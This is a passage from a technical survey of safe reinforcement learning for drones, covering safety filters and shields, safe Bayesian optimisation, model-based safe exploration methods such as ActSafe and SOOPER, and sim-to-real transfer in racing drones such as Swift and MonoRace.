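of the tracking error *z*, with the same matrix *P* for every controller. Whenever the error reaches the edge of the certified region, each controller pushes it back or at least stops it from growing, so the learner can switch at any time, even at random.

Most test flights started near the bottom of the bowl, where *V* was barely 0.1% of its permitted value. Tsai and colleagues therefore simulated another 700 flights from points between 5% and 90% of that value, some with random switching. All 700 stayed inside the certified region.

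For comparison, they trained a policy on 81 other controllers, each stable on its own, for which they found no shared certificate. Under ideal conditions, this policy was as safe as the one with certified controllers. With a 60-millisecond sensing delay, the certified policy remained safe on every flight and the uncertified one on only 2%. This doesn't prove the certificate's value, because the certificate doesn't cover delays and the uncertified controllers also spanned a wider range of reactions, including stronger ones. Strong reactions to outdated measurements are a common cause of instability. At 100 milliseconds, none of the policies was safe.

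The restriction leaves the policy little to learn. The learned policy reduced the average hovering error to 10.9 millimetres, from 13.3 with a fixed controller from the middle of the list. "Safe" in the proof means only that the tracking error stays within set bounds, so a certified controller will follow a planned path even if it leads into a wall.

### An alternative without a filter

*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (July 2026) warns that projecting commands onto a safe set may make learning unstable. It instead limits a cost that covers collisions and flying too close to obstacles. The policy sends velocity commands to a conventional controller. The simulated area measured 40 by 40 metres, and a flight counted as a success if the drone completed it without a collision.

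| Training | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles | 300 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit | 86.7% | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| Cost limit | 96.9% | 90.6% | 86.7% |
| Cost limit, obstacles added gradually | 96.9% | 95.3% | 94.5% |

The limit helped, but in the densest setting the best policy still failed on about one flight in 18. The results do not report violations during training or include a policy with a filter for comparison, so they do not test the warning about instability. Chattering is some evidence for that warning, but in experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, training with the filter and a correction penalty made flights smoother than plain training did.

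### What the guarantee assumes

A proof that a safety filter works applies only to the drone as modelled. If the falling drone carries a parcel that adds a quarter to its weight, the same thrust gives a net braking of only 5.9 m/s², and the drone needs 8.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. A filter that still uses the old weight would calculate that the drone can stop with 2.9 metres to spare, although it can no longer avoid the ground.

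Sensor range also limits the guarantee. The laser scanner in the lightweight study has a range of 4 metres. A drone that first detects an obstacle at that distance must decelerate at 8 m/s² to stop from 8 m/s, and at 15 m/s² to stop from 11 m/s. It may swerve instead, but success rates among 300 obstacles dropped noticeably above 8 m/s. A filter would face the same problem, because it cannot brake for an obstacle before the scanner detects it.

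A wrong velocity estimate, like the one after Hermeler and colleagues' wall collision, is just as serious. A drone moving at 4 m/s needs about 80 cm to stop if it brakes at 9.81 m/s², but a filter using a speed estimate near zero would calculate a stopping distance near zero. Rahmadiansah notes that the filtered drone passed within a millimetre of the edge of its protected zone, which leaves little room for such errors.

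Choosing a bound on disturbances can also involve a compromise. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the difference between predicted and actual motion for the real Crazyflie. The largest error was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so they set the filter's bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. This made the filter less restrictive, but its strict guarantee does not cover the largest errors they had observed.

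Some hazards do not appear in the model. A shield that keeps the drone out of every cell marked as a building cannot ensure that a camera recognises the building. Similarly, a filter could not have kept the West Bridgford police drone in the air by correcting its commands if the filter relied on a model in which all four motor arms were locked in place.

### Too much caution

Allowing for all these errors makes the recoverable set smaller. The zero-risk shield, for example, sent the delivery drone all the way round the buildings. A shield may also slow training by keeping the drone away from experiences that would help it learn the task.

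Allowing a small risk restored the direct route on the grid. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also suggests adjusting the threshold over time, tightening it when the policy starts to approach dangerous areas and relaxing it as the policy improves. But the overview's argument that learning still converges under a shield assumes that the shield's rules stay fixed, so it doesn't apply if the designer keeps adjusting them.

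Better knowledge of the drone can allow less caution without adding risk. If flight data show that downdraughts reduce the falling drone's braking by at most 2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the recoverable set again includes a drone falling at 10 m/s at a height of 8 metres. Collecting such data near the edge of the set is itself risky, which is the subject of the next section.

### Policies that lean on the filter

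A policy trained with a safety filter may never learn to fly safely without it. With a correction weight of 1, the simulated Crazyflie's return fell from 214 to 31 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. The policy had learned to issue commands that worked only because the filter changed them.

Raising the weight to 10 solved most of this problem. The average return was then 210.7 with or without the filter, with almost no loss in performance. Without the filter, however, results varied much more between runs, and the policy still broke some limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on permanently.

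That is sensible advice as long as the filter keeps working. If the filter's computer stops or its position data disappear, the policy has to fly in the conditions that were missing from its training. A large correction penalty is useful even for a drone that should always fly with its filter, because it trains a policy that flies better if the filter fails.

### When no safe command is left

A gust, a late measurement or an error in the model can leave a drone's filter with no acceptable command, but the software must still send something to the motors. Rahmadiansah's filter fell back on the original tracking command, cut to the acceleration limit, and this took the drone into the protected zone. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or the action with the lowest risk. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do something similar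 by softening the limits and looking for the smallest violation. Designers can also train a separate recovery policy, which a later section covers.

It is better to avoid such states. Rahmadiansah recommends flying more slowly, taking obstacles into account earlier or providing more acceleration. Starting training episodes from safe states, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do, also helps, and would have excluded the hopeless starts in Hwangbo and colleagues' experiments.

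Sometimes a safe command exists, but the drone's model of its own dynamics is too uncertain to identify it. Capone and colleagues' filter explores in this case. It normally accepts a command only if even a pessimistic estimate of ḣ satisfies the barrier condition. If no command passes, the drone applies the one with the best optimistic estimate, measures the result and updates its model, repeating this until a command passes. They prove that if measurements are frequent enough, a command passes before the drone leaves the safe set, with a probability that the user can choose.

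In a simulation, a quadrotor that started with no information about how its commands affected its motion explored frequently for about two seconds and then hovered safely. It took up to 100,000 measurements a second, 200 times the rate of the Crazyflie's attitude controller. In 100 simulations at each of several measurement rates, the method failed less often than random exploration, but it still had failures at low rates. The proof also assumes that a safe command always exists, with some margin, so it does not cover the drone falling at 13 metres per second from a height of 8 metres, which has no safe command.

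## Exploring outward from a controller known to be safe

Most operators can start with more knowledge than Capone and colleagues gave their simulated quadrotor. Usually a pilot can already fly the route, or the manufacturer supplies an autopilot that flies it slowly but reliably. A learner can begin with this safe behaviour, try small variations on it, and move further from it only as evidence accumulates.

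### Letting a pilot do the exploring

In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Abbeel and Ng argue that a learner with demonstrations from a competent teacher does not need to explore deliberately at all. They had autonomous helicopters in mind, which could easily crash if an algorithm steered them towards poorly understood states. Their procedure has four steps:

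1. The teacher flies the task several times, and the learner fits a model of the dynamics to the data.
2. The learner computes the policy with the highest return in the model and flies it.
3. If the result is about as good as the teacher's, learning stops.
4. Otherwise the learner adds the new data to its model and goes back to step 2.

The model is accurate where the teacher flew, so the best policy under the model should have a predicted return at least close to the teacher's. If the real flight does much worse than predicted, the model must be wrong about something the aircraft has just encountered, and the new data help to correct it. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of such flights grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

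Abbeel, Ng and two Stanford colleagues used the procedure on a real helicopter in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006). A human pilot demonstrated the manoeuvres, and the learned controllers then performed flips and rolls. The team needed at most three rounds of testing and remodelling.

The proof limits the number of disappointing flights but does not prevent the first, which for a drone may be a crash. Suppose the pilot of the delivery drone always takes the detour. The model then has no data on the gap between the buildings. If it wrongly predicts calm air there, the policy with the highest predicted return flies into the gap, and the learner ends up exploring by accident. The theorem also covers only finite or linear systems. A helicopter is neither, so the Stanford flights are practical evidence, not an application of the proof. The learner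 also only has to match the teacher, so if the teacher is slow, the learner may be slow too.

Simply copying the teacher can fail too. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 100 flights of a simulated helicopter under an existing hovering controller. They stored all 600,000 pairs of states and commands, then had a program repeat the command stored with the most similar state. The helicopter kept crashing because each small mismatch moved it further from the recorded flights, which made the next stored command less suitable.

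### A dial for departures from the baseline

García and Fernández's own algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), keeps the existing controller, which is safe but far from optimal, available as a *baseline controller*. It also stores pairs of states and commands, and treats a state as *known* only if it lies within a set distance of a stored state. García and Fernández set this distance to the average change between successive states under the baseline controller.

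PI-SRL first builds a safe copy of the baseline. Whenever the helicopter reaches an unknown state, the baseline flies it, and the program stores that state paired with the baseline's action. With at most 49,735 stored pairs, the copy hovered without crashing. Its average reward was −85,130 per flight, slightly worse than the baseline's −78,036 (closer to zero is better).

Exploration then starts from the copy. In a known state, PI-SRL adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stored command. In an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the helicopter returns to a known one. PI-SRL replaces a stored command only if the new one led to a better result than expected and the flight's total reward was within 5% of the best so far. Flights that end in a crash therefore rarely affect the policy.

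García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter. The table shows averages per flight, calculated from the totals for 5,000 simulated flights in wind at each setting.

| Risk parameter σ | Crashes | Average reward per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Worse than −36,020 |
| 0.00009 | None | Worse than −36,020 |
| 0.0009 | None | −36,020 |
| 0.009 | A low number | −15,140 |
| 0.09 | More | No better than at 0.009 |

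The middle setting more than halved the copy's losses without a crash. The next setting halved them again, but some helicopters crashed. An evolutionary method that had won a 2009 helicopter competition did slightly better, at −14,260 per flight, but with significantly more crashes.

The right σ is hard to find. García and Fernández suggest starting at 0.0000009 and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high. This is harmless in a simulator, but the operator of a real helicopter would find the limit by doing too much damage. The right scale for σ also differs between tasks. In a simulated car-parking task, σ = 0.09 produced the highest reward and an average of 79 collisions in 500 attempts.

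The result also depends on the starting policy. PI-SRL still learned to hover almost optimally when it started from a policy that crashed occasionally, though with more crashes during learning. When the starting policy crashed on nearly every flight, PI-SRL improved but settled on a mediocre policy.

Even setting exploration noise to zero is safe only while conditions stay the same. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the car's steering, a copied policy that had been free of collisions kept hitting the wall, even without exploration noise.

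### Testing only settings that are probably safe

PI-SRL sorts states into known and unknown but does not estimate how likely a trial is to go wrong. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* estimates this probability, but for the simpler problem of tuning a few parameters in a conventional controller. SafeOpt, introduced by Sui and colleagues in 2015, is the standard algorithm.

Each trial is a complete flight with one group of settings, and its result is a performance score. A Gaussian process then predicts the score of every untested setting θ. The prediction consists of a mean μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ), which is small close to tested settings and large far away from them. SafeOpt permits a flight only if the lower confidence bound reaches a safety threshold:

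$$\mu(\theta) - \beta\,\sigma(\theta) \ \ge\ J_{\min}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and β is 2, so the bound lies two standard deviations below the mean.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Admitted |
| B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Rejected |
| B, after flights with similar settings | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.55 | Admitted |

B has the better predicted score, but too little evidence supports that prediction. SafeOpt can learn about B without flying it, because the model assumes that similar settings perform similarly. It narrows the admitted settings to those that could be the best and those that could help admit new ones, then flies the one with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds.

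With a margin of two standard deviations, a setting whose lower bound lies exactly on the threshold has about a 2.3% chance of having a true score that is too low, if the model's errors follow a bell curve. Thirty independent trials of such settings would have about an even chance of including an unsafe one. Increasing β with the number of trials is more cautious, but Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, kept it at 2 because a drone's battery leaves little time for slow learning.

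SafeOpt can also miss the best controller, because it reaches only settings connected to the starting point by a chain of safe ones. If every route to a better group of settings passes through unstable ones, SafeOpt will never try that group.

### When a safe setting stops being safe

Holzapfel and colleagues tested what happens when the drone itself changes. They tuned four parameters of a Crazyflie's position controller, starting from the manufacturer's defaults. The permitted ranges included many settings that would make the drone unstable. In each round, the drone flew a figure of eight while cameras measured how closely it passed the waypoints.

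Partway through one experiment, the researchers multiplied all the attitude controller's gains by 0.4. This has the same effect as giving the drone 2.5 times the rotational inertia its controller assumes, so a badly distributed parcel could cause a milder version of the same problem.

They compared three algorithms. One version of SafeOpt kept exploring throughout. Another explored for nine rounds and then stayed with its best setting. The third, Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), also explored for nine rounds but kept comparing each measured score with the model's prediction. If the two differed too much, ETSO discarded its old data, returned to the manufacturer's settings and started exploring again.

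| Algorithm | Simulation, gains cut to 65% | Real drone, gains cut to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, exploring throughout | 50 crashes in 50 runs | 2 crashes in 10 trials |
| SafeOpt, exploring for a limited time | No crashes | 2 crashes in 10 trials |
| ETSO | No crashes | No crashes |

The difference on the real drone could be luck. An algorithm with a true crash rate of 20% would complete ten trials without a crash about 11% of the time. The simulation is much stronger evidence against exploring with outdated data.

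SafeOpt's proof assumes that the relationship between settings and performance never changes, but it did change in the experiment. The model still included good scores from before the drone was altered, so SafeOpt kept allowing settings with which the drone could no longer fly.

This does not fully explain what happened to the version that had stopped exploring, since that version survived in simulation. Holzapfel and colleagues point to a second broken assumption, that each round is independent of earlier ones. They paused between rounds, but the previous settings still influenced the next flight. The larger cut in the gains could also be responsible.

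ETSO reset after only some changes. When the path changed from a figure of eight to an hourglass at the same height, performance barely changed and ETSO kept its data. When the new path went up and down, ETSO reset and found better settings than the version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring.

Resetting protects the drone only if it survives until ETSO detects the change, which requires at least one bad score from a flight with the old settings. Holzapfel and colleagues assume that the drone survives this flight and that the backup settings remain safe after every possible change, but neither assumption holds for a drone whose motor arm has folded.

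### Planning for every plausible drone

A position controller can be tuned with four numbers, but a neural network has thousands. Sukhija and colleagues (2024) note in *ActSafe* that methods which keep an explicit set of safe settings are hard to extend beyond a few parameters. Their algorithm, ActSafe, instead learns a model of how the machine moves and uses it to evaluate any policy, including untried ones.

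The data never determine the dynamics exactly, so ActSafe works with a set 𝒬 of models that fit the measurements. A policy π is acceptable if its expected cost stays within the limit *d* under the worst of them:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}} J_c(\pi, f) \ \le\ d$$

Suppose the limit is a 2% chance of a crash, and three models of the delivery drone fit the data equally well. Their estimates of the crash risk on a new route are 0.5%, 1% and 3%. ActSafe rejects the route because the highest estimate is over the limit, even though the average is only 1.5%. If data from a flight along a safer route nearby then rules out the third model, the highest estimate falls to 1% and the new route becomes acceptable.

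For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores the task and selects the acceptable policy that leads through the states where the model is least certain. This reduces the uncertainty, so more policies become acceptable. After those episodes, ActSafe switches to earning reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy tried during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit. Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, not the safety level as in Moldovan and Abbeel. The proof assumes a safe starting policy, smooth dynamics of bounded complexity, and random disturbances that follow a bell curve.

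ActSafe used a Gaussian process to model the dynamics of two simulated balancing tasks and stayed within the safety limits throughout ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average predictions broke the limits.

For simulated robots that steer by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. An untrained network cannot distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour, so they first let the robot collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data. Afterwards, ActSafe violated its limits far less than the algorithms they compared it with. For a drone receiving 50 commands a second, however, 200,000 steps is more than an hour of flight in which crashes are not penalised. As and colleagues suggest that a team could gather such data under supervision, which for a drone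 would probably mean a pilot ready to take over.

### Falling back before the budget runs out

ActSafe decides before take-off whether a policy is safe enough. SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, developed, can also change its mind in flight. It needs a cautious policy, the *policy prior*, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each command, SOOPER adds up three amounts:

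- the cost the flight has already incurred
- the cost it expects if it carries out the command and then follows the cautious policy
- an extra charge for uncertainty about the dynamics along the way

If the total is below the limit, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the cautious policy flies.

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the drone has already accumulated a cost of 6, ignoring discounting. A familiar command with an expected further cost of 2.5 and an uncertainty penalty of 1 brings the total to 9.5, so SOOPER permits it. A less familiar command with the same expected cost but a penalty of 2 brings the total to 10.5, so SOOPER switches to the cautious policy.

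SOOPER counts the cost already incurred, so its limit carries over from step to step, whereas the probabilistic shield's limit resets at every step. But SOOPER's budget covers only a single flight.

SOOPER trains in its learned model between real flights. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from then on. The learner therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can do better by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration at the same time, so SOOPER does not need ActSafe's separate phase of flights unrelated to the task.

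Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the total reward lost during learning. If the dynamics are simple enough to learn efficiently, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

In a test of SOOPER, a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice that policy's reward, and its cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

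The car experiment used real hardware with real delays, but a car can stop and wait, whereas a drone that stops its motors falls. A drone's cautious policy therefore has to keep it flying well from whatever state the learner leaves it in. The experiment also used an ensemble of neural networks to estimate uncertainty, and the theorem applies only if such estimates are reliable.

### Checking a sample of possible worlds

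The worst plausible model is usually too hard to find exactly. ActSafe approximates it, and SOOPER replaces it with a penalty for uncertainty, which can be too cautious. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a finite number of random models and require the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit in each one. If at least one model is close enough to the real machine, the policy is safe there too.

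The number of models depends on how likely a single random draw is to be that close. If this probability is *p*, all *M* draws miss with probability (1 − *p*)^M, so *M* has to be large enough to make this smaller than the permitted chance of failure δ. Vignola and colleagues show that *p* is at least

$$p = e^{-d_x\left(\frac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi\right)}$$

where d_x is the number of quantities that describe the state, *B* limits how far the real dynamics can differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. A quadrotor has 12 such quantities. If *B* and φ are both 1 and δ is 5%, the formula requires about 200 million models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the formal guarantee does not cover those smaller samples.

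ActSafe explores for a fixed number of episodes, and SOOPER adds an exploration bonus whose size needs tuning. Vignola and colleagues instead require each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest expected reward already meets that minimum, they use it unchanged. On a simulated pendulum, their method reached good performance sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

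Their hardware test again used a race car with an obstacle made of tyres, this time with three repetitions. The algorithm started from recordings of real driving, improved on its initial policy and stayed within its cost limit. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training.

The test limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a light touch counted little toward the limit. But the limit applies to the expected total, so like other limits on averages, it is weak when accidents are rare and severe. Vignola and colleagues list limits that hold in every state as future work. They also note that someone has to return the machine to its starting point after each episode, which is harder with a drone than with a toy car because a drone may land on a roof.

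All these guarantees depend on what the designer knows at the start. The first policy has to be safe under every initially plausible model, and one of those models has to describe the real machine accurately. A designer who starts from a simulator must state in advance how large its errors can be. As with a safety filter's bound on gusts, setting this limit too high may rule out every policy, while setting it too low can admit a policy that crashes the real drone.

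## Moving the trial and error into simulation

ActSafe and SOOPER need a safe policy to start from, and a simulator is one place to get one. Many drone projects do all of their learning in simulation. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *NavRL*, regard this as unavoidable because a drone has to collide with things to learn from collisions. Gandhi and colleagues' drone learned from real collisions, but few vehicles would survive them.

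The argument for simulation has three premises:

1. A simulated crash costs nothing.
2. A trained policy needs no further exploration, so engineers can freeze it before the real drone takes off.
3. The simulator contains the hazards that matter, so a policy that avoids them there also avoids them in flight.

If all three hold, trial and error no longer puts anything at risk. Simulated crashes are indeed almost free, but simulators leave out some hazards, and engineers still need real flights before and after training.

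### From measurements to a frozen policy

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained policies for two racing quadrotors of different sizes, the 3-inch and the 5-inch. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A person flies the real drone by hand, and the team uses the recordings to estimate its thrust, its drag and how its motors respond.
2. These numbers go into a short set of equations, which serves as the simulator.
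3. A hundred simulated drones fly at once, each with slightly different numbers, and the learning algorithm improves a single policy from all their flights.
4. The team freezes the policy and loads it onto the real drone without further training, which roboticists call *zero-shot transfer*.

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained drones in simulation for 100 million steps of a hundredth of a second each, or 278 hours of flight. No attempt could last longer than 12 seconds, so the simulated drones made at least 83,000 attempts. The training took 50 minutes on one workstation.

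Simulated crashes still need a penalty, and its size affects how the finished policy flies. Ferede and colleagues' reward gives about one point per metre of progress and subtracts 10 for a crash. A crash loses the equivalent of about ten metres of progress, plus whatever the drone could have earned in the rest of the attempt. In simulation, the 5-inch policy with the highest reward crashed on 2% of its 12-second flights, or about six times per hour of flying. That may be acceptable in a race, but a delivery company would need a much larger penalty.

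### Randomising what nobody knows exactly

The *sim-to-real gap* consists of the differences between a simulator and the real vehicle that can make a simulated policy fail in flight. *E2E-Fly* attributes it mainly to inaccurate dynamics, delays and sensor noise, all of which are difficult to calibrate. With *domain randomisation*, engineers don't commit to one value for each quantity. They draw new values for every simulated flight, so the policy has to cope with a whole range of drones. Some recent ranges for quadrotors are:

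- **Mass and balance:** *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) varies mass by up to 10% and inertia by up to 20%, and shifts the centre of gravity by up to 1 cm.
- **Drag and delay:** *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies drag by up to 50% and the delay from 4 to 36 milliseconds. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) uses a narrower range of 30 to 40 milliseconds and keeps the delay constant within each attempt.
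- **Disturbances and sensor noise:** *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pushes the drone with random forces of up to 10% of its weight and adds errors to its measurements of rotation and acceleration. The policy and the controller beneath it both work with these noisy measurements. A second network, which estimates returns during training and never flies, receives the exact values.

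A simulator can vary its images too. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) randomised the lighting, the viewpoint, the background and the look of the gates. A policy trained on these simulated images flew a real quadrotor about as well as one trained on real data.

### What robustness costs

Feedback can easily correct some errors. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) varies gravity between simulated flights, so the same thrust can make one drone climb and another sink. The policy learns to adjust its thrust whenever the velocity is wrong. On a real drone, this also compensates for a misjudged weight or a low battery.

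Feedback can't help a drone that is already braking as hard as it can. Take the earlier example of a drone that detects an obstacle 4 metres ahead and can just stop from 8 m/s by braking at 8 m/s². Now suppose that braking is proportional to thrust and that the simulator varies thrust by a fraction *p* in either direction. The highest speed from which even the weakest simulated drone can stop is

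$$v = \sqrt{2 \cdot 8(1-p) \cdot 4} = 8\sqrt{1-p}$$

The table shows what happens if a policy flies at this speed and the real drone has 15% less thrust than the engineers measured.

| Randomisation of thrust | Speed | Result on the real drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 m/s | Hits the wall at 3.1 m/s |
| ±10% | 7.6 m/s | Hits the wall at 1.8 m/s |
| ±20% | 7.2 m/s | Stops 24 cm short |
| ±30% | 6.7 m/s | Stops 71 cm short |

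If the measurement was right after all, the policy trained with 30% randomisation is 16% slower than necessary.

A real learner may not protect the weakest drone, because it maximises the average reward. With 30% randomisation, a policy that flies at 7.2 m/s crashes one simulated drone in six, but if the crash penalty is small, it may still earn a higher average reward than a slower policy.

Ferede and colleagues measured the same trade-off. They trained policies with different amounts of randomisation and flew each one three times on the real 3-inch drone, for 12 seconds per flight.

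| Randomisation | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in real flight | Crashes in 1,000 simulated flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 to 7 | 6 |
| 10% | 46 | 38 or 39 | 3 |
| 20% | 43 | 35 or 36 | 0 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 0 |

The policy trained without randomisation failed on every real flight. Of the policies trained with randomisation, the one with 10% was the fastest on the real drone. The evidence that more than 10% is safer comes only from the simulator, where the difference was three crashes in 1,000 flights.

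Randomisation protects a drone only if its parameters fall within the chosen range. Even with 30% randomisation, the policy trained for the 3-inch drone crashed the 5-inch drone in 99.8% of simulated flights, because the two drones' parameter ranges did not overlap. A general policy trained on ranges wide enough for both drones could fly either, but it passed only 31 gates with the real 3-inch drone.

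### Swift and its 50 seconds of real data

Instead of randomising the drone's dynamics, engineers can correct the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues did this for Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They first trained a policy in simulation and flew it on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so errors in its own camera-based estimate could not mislead the policy. The team then compared the recorded accelerations with the simulator's predictions and added the difference to the simulator:

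$$a_{\text{corrected}} = a_{\text{simulated}} + a_{\text{residual}}(s, c)$$

Here *s* is the drone's state and *c* is the commanded thrust. The residual comes from the five most similar moments in the recordings. The researchers fitted Gaussian processes that generate realistic random drift for the camera-based estimate. Training then continued for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of corrections changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

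In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or realistic camera errors, Swift's policy completed its laps, while a policy trained with domain randomisation completed none. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, because their method had real data and the others did not. The outcome also depends on whether the randomised range covers the actual errors, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the success of Ferede and colleagues. They used motion capture on every flight, so their policies never had to cope with camera drift.

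Swift's corrections apply to one drone on one track. The team had to fly an uncorrected policy on a real drone at racing speed to get them, so this use of simulation still required a risky trial.

### MonoRace

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, October 2026) describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology that uses only one camera and motion sensors, with no external tracking system. Co-author Guido de Croon said in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the policy learned to fly from scratch over "millions of tries" in a stripped-down physics simulator.

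This simulator produced no images, which made it very fast. A separate perception system finds the gates in the camera image, calculates the drone's position from their corners and combines it with the motion sensors' readings. The policy uses the resulting estimate to send commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

The team also made the simulated gates smaller. The real openings were 1.5 metres wide, but the simulated drone, modelled as a single point, had to pass through openings of 40 to 55 cm. This left room for the real drone's width and for some error in its position.

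At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the 966-gram drone completed two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, reaching 28.23 metres per second (about 102 km/h). It also won a knockout tournament against three human world champions, although the results list no finishing times for the final. But at the next championship, in January 2026, a human pilot narrowly beat an AI competitor in the final, according to MEA Tech Watch's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

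Bahnam and colleagues trained six policies for the 2025 event, each named after its fastest time in seconds, and report real-flight success rates for two of them. M23, the most reliable, succeeded on 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), and the team attributes most of the five failures to development or hardware problems. M17, which won the time trial, completed five of seven flights and crashed on the other two. M23 trained with more randomisation than M17, but the team also capped its reward for speed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomisation.

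In the simulator, with all parameters varied by up to 30%, each policy completed about 90% of 100 flights. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crashes less accurately because the simulator does not accurately model errors in the camera-based position estimate.

### Hazards that nobody simulated

Both of M17's crashes began with its accelerometer, which could measure up to 16 g. The policy produced thrusts of up to 7 g, and vibration pushed the readings past the limit. The sensor then gave wrong values, so the drone could no longer estimate its own motion correctly. Hermeler and colleagues' autopilot had the opposite fault and rejected correct measurements after a collision.

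The Delft team solved the problem by using the drone model's predicted acceleration in place of the measured one whenever the two differed by more than 22 m/s². M17 completed two of four flights before this change and all three afterwards. A drone with an even chance of success would complete three in a row one time in eight, so the flight counts alone are weak evidence. But when the team reanalysed a crash recording with the new method, the estimated path correctly led into the gate the drone had hit.

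Other crashes happened because long camera cables bent under high thrust and touched other components. The interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights, two of which ended in crashes. On one of those two, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

The policy helped cause both problems by accelerating so hard. A reward for speed pushes the vehicle towards its physical limits, where aerodynamic effects are harder to predict and hardware is more likely to fail in unexpected ways. Effects that the simulator omits are therefore most dangerous with the fastest policies.

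Other hazards are well known but missing from training. MonoRace had no way to detect other drones, and in a race with four of them it flew into one that it was about to lap. Swift did not detect its opponents either. It lost ten races, four because it collided with the opponent and four because it collided with a gate.

### Policies that exploit the simulator

A learner can also find behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. An early MonoRace policy switched the motors almost exclusively between minimum and maximum power, and the real motors overheated. The simulator does not model motor temperature, so nothing in training discouraged this style of flying. Bahnam and colleagues added a penalty for large changes in the motor commands.

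*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem. Jerky movements may be optimal in a simulator with idealised dynamics, but on a real drone they strain the rotors and weaken control. That project also penalises jerky commands.

The policy that Ferede and colleagues trained without randomisation had the highest simulated reward of the four 3-inch policies and the lowest real-world reward. It may have exploited the simulator's exact parameter values, or it may just not have been trained on any others.

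Randomisation makes such exploits harder, because a trick that depends on one exact value fails on most of the simulated drones. But it can't prevent overheating if the simulator doesn't model motor heating.

### The first real flight is still a trial

Freezing a policy stops its random exploration. In NavRL, for example, the policy picks velocities at random from a learned distribution during training but always uses the distribution's average in flight. Even so, nobody knows how the first real flight will go. Ferede and colleagues' policy without randomisation crashed on 0.6% of simulated flights and then failed on all three real ones. If its true failure rate had been 0.6%, the probability of three failures in a row would have been about one in 4.6 million.

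The engineers also explore by trial and error. During the Abu Dhabi competition, the Delft team tried different rewards, training settings and amounts of randomisation, and every new policy needed a first flight. Premise 2 is therefore true of the policy but not of the whole project.

Engineers can make these flights less risky. Kaufmann and colleagues removed one source of error by using motion capture for Swift's first flights. Crashes and repairs could shift the camera on Bahnam and colleagues' drone. After one, they flew a slower, safer policy around the track, much like a baseline controller, and used the recording to recalibrate the camera before racing the faster policy again.

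### A shield for the frozen policy

NavRL adds a check on every command in flight. Its training software can run thousands of simulated quadrotors at once, and the experiments trained 1,024 for about ten hours on a single graphics processor. The quadrotors flew at up to 2 metres per second among 350 fixed obstacles and 60 moving ones, and the software added 20 more moving obstacles whenever more than 80% of flights succeeded. With 100 moving obstacles, this gradual approach reached a success rate of 81%, compared with 62% when training started with all 100.

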